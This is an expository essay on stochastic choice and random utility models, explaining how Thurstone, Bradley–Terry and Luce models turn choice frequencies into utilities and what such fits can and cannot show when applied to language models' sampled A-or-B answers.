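# Random utility and stochastic choice theory as grounds for reading a language model's sampled choices as preferences

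## Choice frequencies, preferences and utility

Stochastic choice theory describes choosers who do not always pick the same option when given the same choice again. Psychologists and economists have built models of such choosers since the 1920s. In a random utility model, for example, each option has a utility, a number that is higher for options the chooser favours more. These utilities vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility at that moment. Since 2025 researchers have fitted models of this family to the answers of language models, and some conclude that language models have preferences, or even systems of values. Whether the fitted utilities support that conclusion depends on what a preference is and on why a language model gives different answers to the same question.

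In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give language models forced choices, which are questions that allow only two answers. Each prompt describes two outcomes, labelled A and B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tells the model to reply with only the letter. The outcomes include receiving a kayak and receiving a horse. Suppose a researcher gives a model this pair 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and it picks the horse 70 times. The 70 per cent estimates a choice probability, the chance that the model picks the horse over the kayak. It is much less clear what else this figure measures. It might reflect how far the model ranks the horse above the kayak, or the share of conversations in which it ranked the horse higher, if its ranking varies, or only how it handles the letters A and B.

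### How a model comes to answer A or B

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe the next step for a question with a one-letter answer. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

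$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities.

At a fixed temperature, the odds between two letters depend only on the gap between their logits. At temperature 1, odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a gap of about 0.85. With the same gap, the model picks the horse about 84 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 60 per cent of the time at temperature 2, and that share approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches 0. Because the same logits can produce all these frequencies, a choice frequency reported without its temperature is hard to interpret.

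Each of the hundred conversations is a separate instance (running session) of the model, with the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. When the prompt is identical and the reply is a single letter, every instance computes practically the same logits, and only the random draw differs. If the model writes out its reasoning first, however, each token of the reasoning is also sampled, so two instances can reach different letters by different arguments.

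A model computes its token probabilities before sampling, so a researcher with access to them doesn't need to sample repeatedly. *Social Priors* (2026) reads each choice from the probabilities of the two option letters as the first token, and tests every pair in both orders. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on moral dilemmas. They describe treating a first-token probability as the model's preference as an assumption, and note that models allowed to elaborate before answering have reached different conclusions.

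When a model's choice probabilities are hidden, as they are for many commercial models, researchers have to estimate them by sampling repeatedly and counting the answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times at temperature 1. Ten samples give only a rough estimate for a single pair of options, because even a fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in ten flips about 17 per cent of the time. Estimates for a whole set of options are steadier, since each option appears in many pairs.

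Researchers pool answers from many instances because they want to assess the model, and one answer doesn't show how often it would have chosen the other option. A developer releases a set of weights that will run as many instances, so it needs to know how they behave in general. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* lists the possible importance of model preferences among the company's research subjects, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the welfare of the model as a whole. A user, however, receives one sampled response, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, so conversations can differ a good deal even when the average is stable.

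Pooled answers also usually differ in more than the instance that gave them. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) collected twenty answers per pair at temperature 0, ten with the options in one order and ten with the order reversed. Since temperature 0 involves no random draw, the ten answers in one order should be nearly identical. A pooled share near 50 per cent would therefore mostly mean that the model chose a different option when the order was reversed. At temperature 1, the random draw alone might produce the same share.

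### Preference relations and utility functions

In decision theory, a preference is a relation between options. Usually $x \succ y$ means that the chooser prefers $x$ to $y$, $x \sim y$ means that the chooser is indifferent between them, and $x \succeq y$ means that one or the other holds. Theorists commonly require this relation to meet two conditions.

Completeness requires that for any two options the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is not obvious that people meet this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and she need not be indifferent, since she may have no common measure for the two losses. A forced choice hides this possibility, because a model that has to reply A or B will produce data that look complete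 whether or not anything in it ranks the two options. Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random.

Transitivity requires that if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$. The standard argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each exchange, and can keep trading in a circle until her money runs out. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If lengths were not transitive, nobody would know what a number for length meant, and he thought the same of preference. On his view, intransitive choices do not express preferences at all. Yet transitivity can fail in seemingly innocent cases. If each cup in a row of a thousand coffees has one more grain of sugar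 than the last, a drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between all neighbours but still prefers one end of the row to the other.

If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function $u$ can represent them by giving each option a number such that $u(x) > u(y)$ exactly when $x \succ y$. This utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. If a chooser ranks a horse above a kayak and a kayak above ten dollars, then 3, 2 and 1 are correct utilities, and so are 900, 2 and 1.

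Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the distances between utilities, as a temperature scale does, and requires more evidence than ordinal utility. The usual method, which Frank Ramsey began in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, uses lotteries. We assign the horse a utility of 1 and the ten dollars a utility of 0. If the chooser finds a kayak for sure exactly as good as a lottery that gives the horse with probability 0.6 and the ten dollars otherwise, the kayak has utility 0.6. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, and the method works only for a chooser whose preferences over lotteries follow the rules of expected utility.

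An ordinal utility function represents only a ranking. It does not measure pleasure, as nineteenth-century economists thought utility did, and it does not specify whether the ranking came from a feeling, a rule, a calculation, or the statistics of a training text. It also cannot explain why the horse is chosen 70 per cent of the time. If $u(\text{horse}) > u(\text{kayak})$ and the chooser always takes the option with the higher utility, the horse should be chosen 100 per cent of the time.

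Inferring a preference from choice frequencies requires a rule. One rule is that the model prefers an option if it picks it at least half of the time. Wasson and colleagues test choices against that threshold and a stricter one of nine in ten, so a share of 70 per cent passes the first and fails the second. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of choices between films, instead measures the share of repeated answers that match the majority answer, and a model passes if the average over pairs is at least 0.95. A model that answered every pair 70 to 30 would score 0.70 and fail. The models of Thurstone, of Bradley and Terry, and of Luce have no such cut-offs and use the size of the share to place the options on a scale.

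### Preference as a pattern of choice and as a state of mind

People who agree on all these definitions can still disagree about what the relation $\succ$ describes. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Economists call this approach revealed preference. In its simplest form, $x$ counts as at least as good as $y$ if the chooser picks $x$ from some set that also contains $y$.

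Under this simple definition, the model in the hundred conversations is indifferent between the horse and the kayak, because it sometimes picked each when the other was on offer, so each counts as at least as good as the other. A split of 99 to 1 would give the same result. For sampled answers, then, the choice-pattern view needs a definition in terms of probabilities. It also needs some requirement of stability, or any run of coin flips would reveal a preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 language models, defines preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". How stable they must be is a matter of judgement. If a pattern recurs when the same prompt is run again but disappears when the options swap places, it is a regularity in how the model responds to that prompt, and it would be a stretch to call it a preference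 for horses.

The choice-pattern view requires nothing in particular of a model's internal workings. When Chawla and colleagues refer to a model's preferences, they mean that it behaves *as if* preference orderings had generated its behaviour. This claim is easier to establish than one about internal states, but it is also less significant, because plants and institutions can make orderly choices too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups machines with them as agents without states of mind, whose preferences can only be "reconstructed from choice". Someone would have to argue that language models belong in that group.

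On the rival view, a preference is a state of the chooser that, together with beliefs, explains what the chooser does. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a view of this kind, and economists generally did not follow Samuelson in dropping the mental notion of preference. The main argument for it is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. For example, someone may buy fluoride toothpaste because she prefers healthy teeth and believes that fluoride protects them. If she stops believing this, she will buy another brand. Her purchases alone would suggest that her preferences had changed, even though she still prefers healthy teeth.

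The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people also choose out of commitment, such as to a tradition or a moral rule, so a choice need not show what the chooser thinks best for herself. If a model's preferences are defined by its choices, researchers studying AI welfare need a separate argument to show that the model is better off when it gets what it picks.

Sampled answers would count as preferences in the mental-state sense only if some state in the model ranked the options and helped to produce the answer, so that changing the state would change the choice. The researcher would also need some idea of what the model believes, or represents, about the consequences of its reply. In the horse question, the model's answer doesn't affect whether anyone gets a horse. The reply is closer to a person's answer in a survey, which can reflect a wish for privacy or status, or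 a game of pretence. Mazeika and colleagues accept that they mainly collect stated preferences of this sort. Wang and colleagues instead make the model carry out the task it picks, so the choice has a consequence. This answers one objection, but a model could still pick a task because training has taught it what an assistant ought to choose.

### What a mixed frequency could express

Both views leave open why the answers are mixed. One possibility is that the model is a single chooser with one set of utilities, in which the horse ranks slightly above the kayak, and that noise sometimes reverses the comparison. The 70 per cent would then measure the gap between the two utilities relative to the noise.

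The population reading supposes that the model has several rankings and uses one of them on each trial. In 70 trials out of a hundred, it uses a ranking with the horse on top. Chawla and colleagues find this plausible because language models learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators who may judge the same comparison differently. If they are right, the 70 per cent measures how common the horse-first rankings are but not the strength of the preference, since every one of those rankings might put the horse far ahead.

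Or the split may come from how the question is put. Suppose the horse stands first in fifty of the trials and the model picks it in all fifty, then picks it in only twenty of the fifty trials where it stands second. The pooled figure is again 70, but the model's choices depend heavily on position. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between a car and \$3,000. It took the money in both orders at \$10,000 and the car in both orders at \$1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging answers over both orders before fitting utilities made those utilities predict other choices much better. However, a mere habit of writing "A" when two options are close would produce the same improvement, so the improvement does not establish that the letter expresses anything.

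A researcher cannot tell these explanations apart from choices between a single pair of options, since each explanation can be tuned to give 70 out of 100. The researcher also needs choices involving third and fourth options, in both orders and in other wordings. Several answers from the same conversation would help too, because a hundred conversations with one question each provide no evidence of whether the model keeps one ranking within a conversation or draws a new one for every reply.

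## How Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce turn choice frequencies into utilities

In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed a rule for turning choice shares into utilities, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed another. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived Bradley and Terry's rule from a more basic condition. To illustrate all three, suppose a chooser picks the horse over the kayak in two trials out of three, the kayak over ten dollars in three out of four, and the horse over ten dollars in six out of seven.

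### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure how people compare things like shades of grey, weights and samples of handwriting. Someone who lifts the same two weights many times will not always call the same one heavier. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone explained this by supposing that an object makes a slightly different impression on each occasion. He called the impression a "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because the law did not depend on the answer.

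Let the impressions of an option $x$ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The mean is the option's place on the scale, or its utility, and the standard deviation measures how much the impressions vary. On each trial the chooser gets one impression of $x$ and one of $y$, and picks the option with the higher one. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal, with mean $\mu_x - \mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. The chance that this difference lies above zero is therefore

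$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below $z$.

Thurstone's complete law also has a term for impressions that vary together, as when a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both of two handwriting samples. He thought it safe to omit this term for complex objects such as handwriting. His simplest version, Case V, omits it and gives all options the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of the scale. Inverting the formula then converts a choice share $P$ into a gap of $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$ between the two options.

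The chooser picks the horse over the kayak two times in three, which gives a utility gap of 0.61. The chooser picks the kayak over the money three times in four, which gives a gap of 0.95. If we set the money's utility to 0, the kayak's is 0.95 and the horse's is 1.56. From these two shares, the model predicts that the chooser will pick the horse over the money with probability 0.865. The actual share is six in seven, or 0.857.

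This prediction was testable because three shares had to fit only two gaps. If every option has its own standard deviation, three options give more unknowns than shares. Thurstone calculated that a researcher then needs at least four options, which give six pairs for six unknowns.

Thurstone denied that he was assuming a normal distribution. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing of objects that makes the impressions of any one object normally distributed. This definition can still be tested, because the spacing that makes impressions of one object normal must also do so for its neighbours. He wanted researchers to try other shapes, such as triangular distributions, and kept the normal one because it agreed closely with his data.

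Thurstone stated his law for one observer who judges each pair many times, then extended it to groups in which each judge sees each pair once. He considered the extension safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group "in some curious way". The same formula can therefore fit one person's inconsistent judgments or disagreement within a group, so a good fit is not evidence for one over the other.

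### Bradley and Terry's ratio of scores

Bradley and Terry, two statisticians, gave each option a positive score $v$ and let the odds between two options equal the ratio of their scores:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{v_x}{v_x + v_y}$$

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used this model in 1929 to rank chess players from tournaments in which some of them had not played each other. In the running example, scores of 6 for the horse, 3 for the kayak and 1 for the money reproduce all three shares: 6/(6+3) = 0.67 for the horse over the kayak, 3/(3+1) = 0.75 for the kayak over the money, and 6/(6+1) = 0.86 for the horse over the money.

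Researchers normally estimate the scores from the shares. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable. With these scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For instance, if the chooser faces each pair 100 times, and the horse has a score of 6 and the other two options have scores of 3 and 1, the horse should win about 152 of its 200 contests. Zermelo's procedure starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them one after another until predicted and actual wins agree.

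Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. With $u = \ln v$, the horse has utility 1.79, the kayak 1.10 and the money 0, and

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_x - u_y)}}$$

This S-shaped function of the gap is called the logistic curve. It also gives the probability that a language model at temperature 1 chooses one of two letters over the other, given the gap between their logits. Elo chess ratings use the same curve with a different unit, so odds of six to one correspond to a lead of about 311 rating points.

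The model implies that odds multiply. The odds are 2 to 1 for the horse over the kayak and 3 to 1 for the kayak over the money, so they must be 2 × 3 = 6 to 1 for the horse over the money, because the kayak's score cancels. Economists call an equivalent condition Luce's Product Rule, and it is the classical way to characterise the model when all choices are between two options (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*). This condition is stricter than transitivity, which would require only that the horse be chosen over the money more often than not.

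Real choosers can break this rule. Suppose the first two shares stay at 67 and 75 per cent but the chooser picks the horse over the money only 60 per cent of the time. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, and no three scores can produce all three shares. A fitting program will still return scores, here about 2.4, 1.8 and 1. These predict shares of 56, 65 and 70 per cent, each off by about ten percentage points. They rank the options in the same order as before, so the poor fit would not show in a report that gave only the ranking. To learn whether the utilities describe the choices, a researcher has to compare predicted with observed shares, preferably for pairs not used in the fitting.

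Thurstone's Case V imposes a similar restriction, but it adds values of $\Phi^{-1}$ where the Bradley–Terry model multiplies odds. For the horse against the money, Case V gives 0.865 and Bradley–Terry gives 0.857. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recalls that Luce's own book contained a table showing how little the two models' predictions differ. In the example, a researcher would need around 7,000 trials of that one pair before the difference reached twice its standard error. With ten or twenty answers per pair, a researcher can for most purposes use whichever model is more convenient.

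### Luce's axiom about menus

Luce, a mathematical psychologist, considered choices from menus of any size. He started from a condition on choice probabilities alone, without assuming impressions or noise. Under his choice axiom, the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are on the menu. If the chooser takes the horse twice as often as the kayak when only these two are on offer, she must still take it twice as often as the kayak when ten dollars is added to the menu. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

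The ratio formula follows quickly. Take the largest menu and let $v_i$ be the probability that the chooser picks option $i$ from it. Now strike some options off, leaving a smaller menu $S$. By the axiom, the odds among the remaining options do not change, so their probabilities keep the same proportions. They must also add up to 1. The only way to satisfy both requirements is to divide each old probability by the total of those that remain:

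$$P_S(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

For a menu of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, the chooser picks from the full menu with probability 0.6 for the horse, 0.3 for the kayak and 0.1 for the money. Without the money, the horse's probability is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Without the horse, the kayak's is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and without the kayak, the horse's is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Conversely, a chooser who follows the formula satisfies the axiom, because the ratio of two scores does not depend on the rest of the menu.

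An experiment that offers only pairs can show whether odds multiply, but not whether the odds between horse and kayak stay the same when a third option is added.

Luce's axiom also leaves open what the scores mean. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) proved that the axiom is equivalent to a description in which the chooser has an ordinary preference, without degrees, and always picks one of the best options on the menu. When several options are equally good, she chooses among them at random by a tie-breaking rule. The chooser in the example sometimes picks each of the three options, so on this description she is indifferent between them, and 6, 3 and 1 describe only how she breaks the tie, not how much she likes each option. We cannot tell from choice shares whether this description is right or whether she likes horses much more than money, because both generate exactly the same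 shares.

### The noise that produces Luce's formula

Although Luce's axiom mentions no noise, a random utility model can generate his formula. Let the utility of option $i$ on a given trial be $\ln v_i + X_i$, where the noise $X_i$ is drawn independently for each option from the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential. Its formula is

$$P(X \leq x) = e^{-e^{-x}}$$

and its curve is lopsided, with a longer tail towards high values. Two researchers, Holman and Marley, showed in the 1960s that a chooser who always takes the option with the highest utility on the trial then follows Luce's formula exactly, for menus of every size.

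The proof is short. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time $Y$, the kind of time that passes before a random event such as a radioactive decay. The utility of option $i$ is therefore $\ln v_i - \ln Y_i = \ln(v_i/Y_i)$, which is highest for the option with the smallest $Y_i/v_i$. That quantity is also an exponential waiting time, for an event that happens at an average rate of $v_i$. One can picture an alarm clock for each option that rings at random moments, the horse's six times an hour on average, the kayak's three times and the money's once. The chooser takes the option whose clock rings first. Ten rings come in an average hour and six of them are the horse's, so the horse wins with probability 0.6. In symbols,

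$$P_S(i) = \int_0^\infty v_i e^{-v_i y} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-v_j y}\, dy = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

In this picture, irrelevant alternatives also don't affect the odds between two options, because removing the money's clock leaves the other two clocks unchanged.

The economist Daniel McFadden, who independently published a proof connecting Gumbel noise with Luce's axiom in 1974, applied the model to travel demand. He recalls in Access Magazine that in 1971, when planners worked with whole traffic zones, he proposed forecasting demand from the choices of individual travellers. He wanted to record facts such as the number of blocks to a bus stop and the waiting time, and use them to forecast how people would respond to a new route. An analyst can build each option's utility from such facts, and Luce's formula, which economists call the logit model, then gives the probability that a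 traveller takes the bus.

A chooser who obeys Luce's formula need not have Gumbel noise if only pairs are on offer. A pairwise choice depends only on the difference between two noise terms, and Luce's formula requires this difference to follow a logistic distribution. Two independent Gumbel variables have a logistic difference, but Yellott found other distributions with the same property, although he did not think them appealing. He proved that when the experiment includes menus of three as well as pairs, only Gumbel noise produces Luce's formula, assuming the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for all of them. Yellott had also conjectured that three options would be enough to distinguish any two types of noise. He later published a counterexample to that conjecture, which did not affect his theorem about Luce's axiom.

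Yellott concluded that researchers cannot recover the distribution of the noise from choices unless they assume that the noise is independent across options. Suppose a passing mood adds the same random amount to the utility of every option. That amount cancels from every comparison, so the chooser's decisions do not change. A researcher could therefore add a shared disturbance with any distribution to the model without changing the predicted choice shares.

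He also found a more intuitive condition that picks out Gumbel noise. If someone can choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, it seems reasonable that her probability of choosing coffee should not change when she is instead offered several identical servings of each, in equal numbers. Among models whose noise is independent and identically distributed across options, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this.

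### Near-duplicate options

The drinks example multiplies every option equally, but Luce's formula goes wrong when only one option is duplicated. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) retell the best-known case, which goes back to an objection by the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. A traveller choosing between any two of a yellow bus, a red bus and a train picks each half of the time. Luce's formula gives all three the same score, so when all three are available, it predicts that she picks each one third of the time. Adding a bus of another colour would then raise her chance of travelling by bus from a half to two thirds. The train would far more plausibly keep its half, with the buses splitting the rest equally. The odds between the train and the yellow bus would then change from even to 2 to 1, which violates the axiom.

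The same thing happens with scores of 6, 3 and 1. If a second kayak in another colour, also with a score of 3, joins the menu, the total rises to 13. The horse's share falls from 60 to 46 per cent, and the kayaks' combined share rises from 30 to 46 per cent. A chooser who usually wants the horse more than any kayak has no reason to choose it less often because kayaks now come in two colours.

Debreu's case counts against independent noise more than against random utility itself. If the two kayaks always make nearly the same impression, so that their noise moves together, a random utility model predicts about 60 per cent for the horse, 15 for each kayak and 10 for the money. A study of pairs would not reveal this, because the kayaks would split evenly against each other, each would lose to the horse by 2 to 1, and the odds would all satisfy the product rule. Scores that fit all the pairs perfectly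 can therefore still predict choices from longer menus poorly.

### What choices leave undetermined

Even if the model is exactly right, the data do not fully determine the utilities. Scores of 60, 30 and 10 predict the same choices as 6, 3 and 1. Utilities are the logarithms of these scores, so multiplying every score by ten adds the same constant to every utility. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, as it is for utilities measured with lotteries. A negative utility does not mean that the chooser dislikes the option, unless the researcher has other grounds for treating zero as the line between liking and disliking. The ratio of 6 to 3 means that the chooser takes the horse twice as often as the kayak, but it does not show whether a horse is worth two kayaks to her.

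The unit is equally arbitrary, and these models set it by the spread of the noise. Multiplying a chooser's utilities and the spread of its noise by ten leaves its choice frequencies unchanged. So if the fitted gap between horse and money is twice as large for one language model as for another, the first model may have a stronger preference between them, or its answers may only be less noisy. Halving the sampling temperature of a model that answers with one letter doubles the gap.

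For a single chooser, the relative size of two utility gaps is meaningful only under an assumption about the noise. Suppose the chooser prefers one option in 75 per cent of trials for one pair, and in 99.9 per cent of trials for a different pair. The larger gap is about 4.6 times the smaller if the noise is normal, and about 6.3 times if the noise differences are logistic. The two models nearly agree when choice frequencies are in the middle of the range and diverge when choices are lopsided, where a few more or fewer answers also change the estimate most.

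Unequal noise can distort the distances inferred from choice shares, even when the shares are moderate. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, whose impressions on judges have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. He placed B 1 unit above A, and C 1.5 units above B. Judges would then prefer B to A in 71 per cent of comparisons, and C to B equally often. A researcher who assumed equal noise would wrongly infer that the two distances are equal.

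A chooser who always picks the same option from a pair creates another difficulty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 99 wins in 100 trials imply a log-utility gap of 4.6, and 999 in 1,000 imply 6.9. The gap grows without limit as the share of losses approaches zero, so 100 wins in 100 trials give no finite estimate. The problem also affects other pairs. If the chooser never takes the money over the horse, the money's score must be zero relative to the horse's, which would mean that she never takes the money over the kayak either. In the example, she does so a quarter of the time. A program can produce a finite estimate by stopping early or adding a few imaginary losses, but the size of the gap then depends on the program. The method is therefore least able to measure the strength of the firmest preferences, and at temperature 0 this problem affects nearly every pair.

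### When the more frequent choice has the lower utility

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) explains why we need an assumption about the noise even to infer that an option chosen more than half of the time has the higher utility.

Suppose the difference between the horse's utility and the kayak's varies from trial to trial. In 70 per cent of trials the horse's utility is higher by 1, and in the other 30 per cent the kayak's is higher by 4. The chooser takes the horse 70 per cent of the time, but the average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the kayak has the higher average utility. The noise around that average is +1.5 in 70 per cent of trials and −3.5 in the rest, so it averages zero, as the theory requires. A chooser for whom the horse has the higher average utility could also take it 70 per cent of the time.

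A choice share above one half may not indicate the higher utility when some options have noise of a different shape from others, as when a kayak is usually dull but occasionally irresistible. Skewed noise alone does not cause this problem. The Gumbel distribution is skewed, but when the noise for every option is drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, the skews cancel and the difference between two options' sampled utilities is symmetric around the true gap. A share above one half then indicates the higher utility. The same holds for Thurstone's model with unequal standard deviations, because normal distributions are symmetric.

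Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that such cases arise naturally where a characteristic of the chooser varies. In one of their examples, the chooser can take either 1 for certain or a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her appetite for risk fluctuates, and she takes the gamble in 40 per cent of trials. When she likes risk, though, the gamble appeals to her so strongly that its average utility across all trials is slightly higher than that of the sure payment. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

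Someone might reply that the chooser does prefer the sure payment, since she would rather have it on most days. The result depends on treating the average as the true utility. If the researcher uses the median difference instead, the more frequent choice always has the higher utility, by definition. The average reflects how strongly she feels on each occasion, while the sign of the median depends only on how often she prefers each option. Choosing between them is partly a decision about what should count as the preference of someone whose feelings vary, and collecting more answers cannot settle it.

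The three economists propose solving this problem by recording response times. People generally decide faster when the options are further apart in utility. In the horse example, the chooser would take the kayak quickly, because the gap is 4, and the horse slowly, because the gap is only 1. From this pattern, the researcher could tell that the 70 per cent was misleading. If choices of the kayak are not too fast compared with choices of the horse, the option chosen more often has the higher utility, whatever the shape of the noise. Their condition compares the entire distributions of response times, and it becomes easier to meet as the majority grows.

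A language model that replies with one letter does practically the same computation whether the options are close or far apart, so its response time gives no such evidence. The length of the reasoning a model writes before answering might serve instead, but a researcher would first have to show that the model reasons longer when the options are close.

### Judging and preferring

The formulas contain no term for wanting. Thurstone's observers said which of two weights was heavier, or which handwriting was better, and he allowed the scale to represent any attribute that a person can think of as "more" or "less". He later extended the method to preferences, and in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) he described the move from lifted weights and grey papers to nationalities as "a rather severe test" of the law. He also used paired comparisons to scale how serious people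 considered various offences. The offence judged most serious had the highest value in the same mathematical sense that the option chosen most often has the highest utility, though presumably the people who judged it most serious did not favour it.

Luce's model is also used both for preferences and for other comparisons. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, asked people to compare or rank occupations by prestige and tested whether the answers obeyed the axiom. Such answers need not be preferences, since a respondent can think judges have more prestige than gardeners and still want to be a gardener. When the Bradley–Terry model is applied to sport, its scores represent team strength, and no one is making a choice.

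The tests of fit do not distinguish these uses either. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone calls the law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective", but the law still allows formal checks of internal consistency. Multiplying odds is one such check, and it works equally well for heaviness, prestige and desire. When asked which outcome it would prefer, a language model might therefore make choices that fit scores of 6, 3 and 1 perfectly because it is estimating which outcome costs more, or which one most people would like. To rule out these explanations, a researcher could ask the model those questions directly, compare the resulting scales with the preference scale, and look for cases in which the model does not pick the most expensive option.

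## Which choice patterns the models rule out, and what random utility can mean

Researchers use "random utility" for two ideas. In Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model, each option has a fixed utility, and independent noise raises or lowers it on each trial. The broader idea is a probability distribution over rankings of all the options. On each trial one ranking comes up, and the chooser takes the option on the menu that ranks highest in it. Around 1960, H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak asked which choice probabilities such a distribution could produce. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne answered the question for any finite set of options, provided the researcher has choices from every possible menu.

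A choice probability can mean two things, as He and Natenzon (2023) point out in *Moderate Utility*. In economic studies of demand, a probability of 0.7 for the horse over the kayak means that 70 per cent of a population of consumers prefer the horse. In psychology it usually means that one person, asked repeatedly, picks the horse 70 per cent of the time. The single-chooser reading of a language model's answers uses the psychological meaning, and the population reading uses the economic one.

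The two ideas overlap, because noisy utilities fall in some order on every trial. With Luce's scores of 6 for the horse, 3 for the kayak and 1 for the money, the order on a trial is horse, kayak, money with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the exact reverse with probability of about 0.03. A crowd could have fixed rankings in the same proportions, with 45 per cent of people always ranking the options horse, kayak, money, about 3 per cent always ranking them in reverse, and each of the other four rankings as common as the noise makes it. Questioning a random member each time would give the same shares from every menu as the single noisy chooser. So even a perfect fit of the Bradley–Terry model is no evidence against the population reading. The data can only count against the single chooser, which they do when they contain patterns that one set of utilities with ordinary noise could not produce.

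### Three consistent rankings that make a cycle

The simplest such pattern needs three people. Anna ranks the options horse, kayak, money. Ben ranks them kayak, money, horse, and Carla ranks them money, horse, kayak. Two of the three prefer the horse to the kayak, two prefer the kayak to the money, and two prefer the money to the horse. If a researcher asks one of them at random to make each pairwise choice, each majority preference has a choice probability of 2/3, and the three preferences form a cycle.

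This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. All three people have transitive preferences. A researcher who fitted the Bradley–Terry model to their pooled answers would get three equal scores, predict an even split for every pair, and perhaps conclude that the chooser was indifferent, even though none of the three people is indifferent.

The population reading still rules something out. No ranking can place the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the money and the money over the horse all at once. At most two of these statements hold in any one ranking, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2:

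$$P(a \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } c) + P(c \text{ over } a) \leq 2$$

Choice theorists call this the triangle inequality, because it is equivalent to $P(c \text{ over } a) \leq P(c \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } a)$, which has the same form as the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Anna, Ben and Carla reach the limit exactly, since three times 2/3 is 2. If each share in the cycle were 70 per cent, the total would be 2.1, and no population of people with consistent rankings could have produced it. With three options and questions about pairs only, choice shares fit the population reading if and only if they satisfy the inequality in both directions round the cycle.

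### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Conditions on a single noisy chooser are usually transitivity rules for probabilities. Each rule applies when the chooser picks option $a$ over $b$ at least half of the time and $b$ over $c$ at least half of the time, for example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that she pick $a$ over $c$ at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires the probability of $a$ over $c$ to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, here 0.6, unless all three are equal. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that probability to be at least the larger of the two, 0.8. The strong condition therefore implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one.

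A model implies the strong condition if its noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The choice probability then depends only on the gap between the two utilities. The gap from $a$ to $c$ is the sum of the gaps from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, so it is at least as large as either. Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model are both of this kind.

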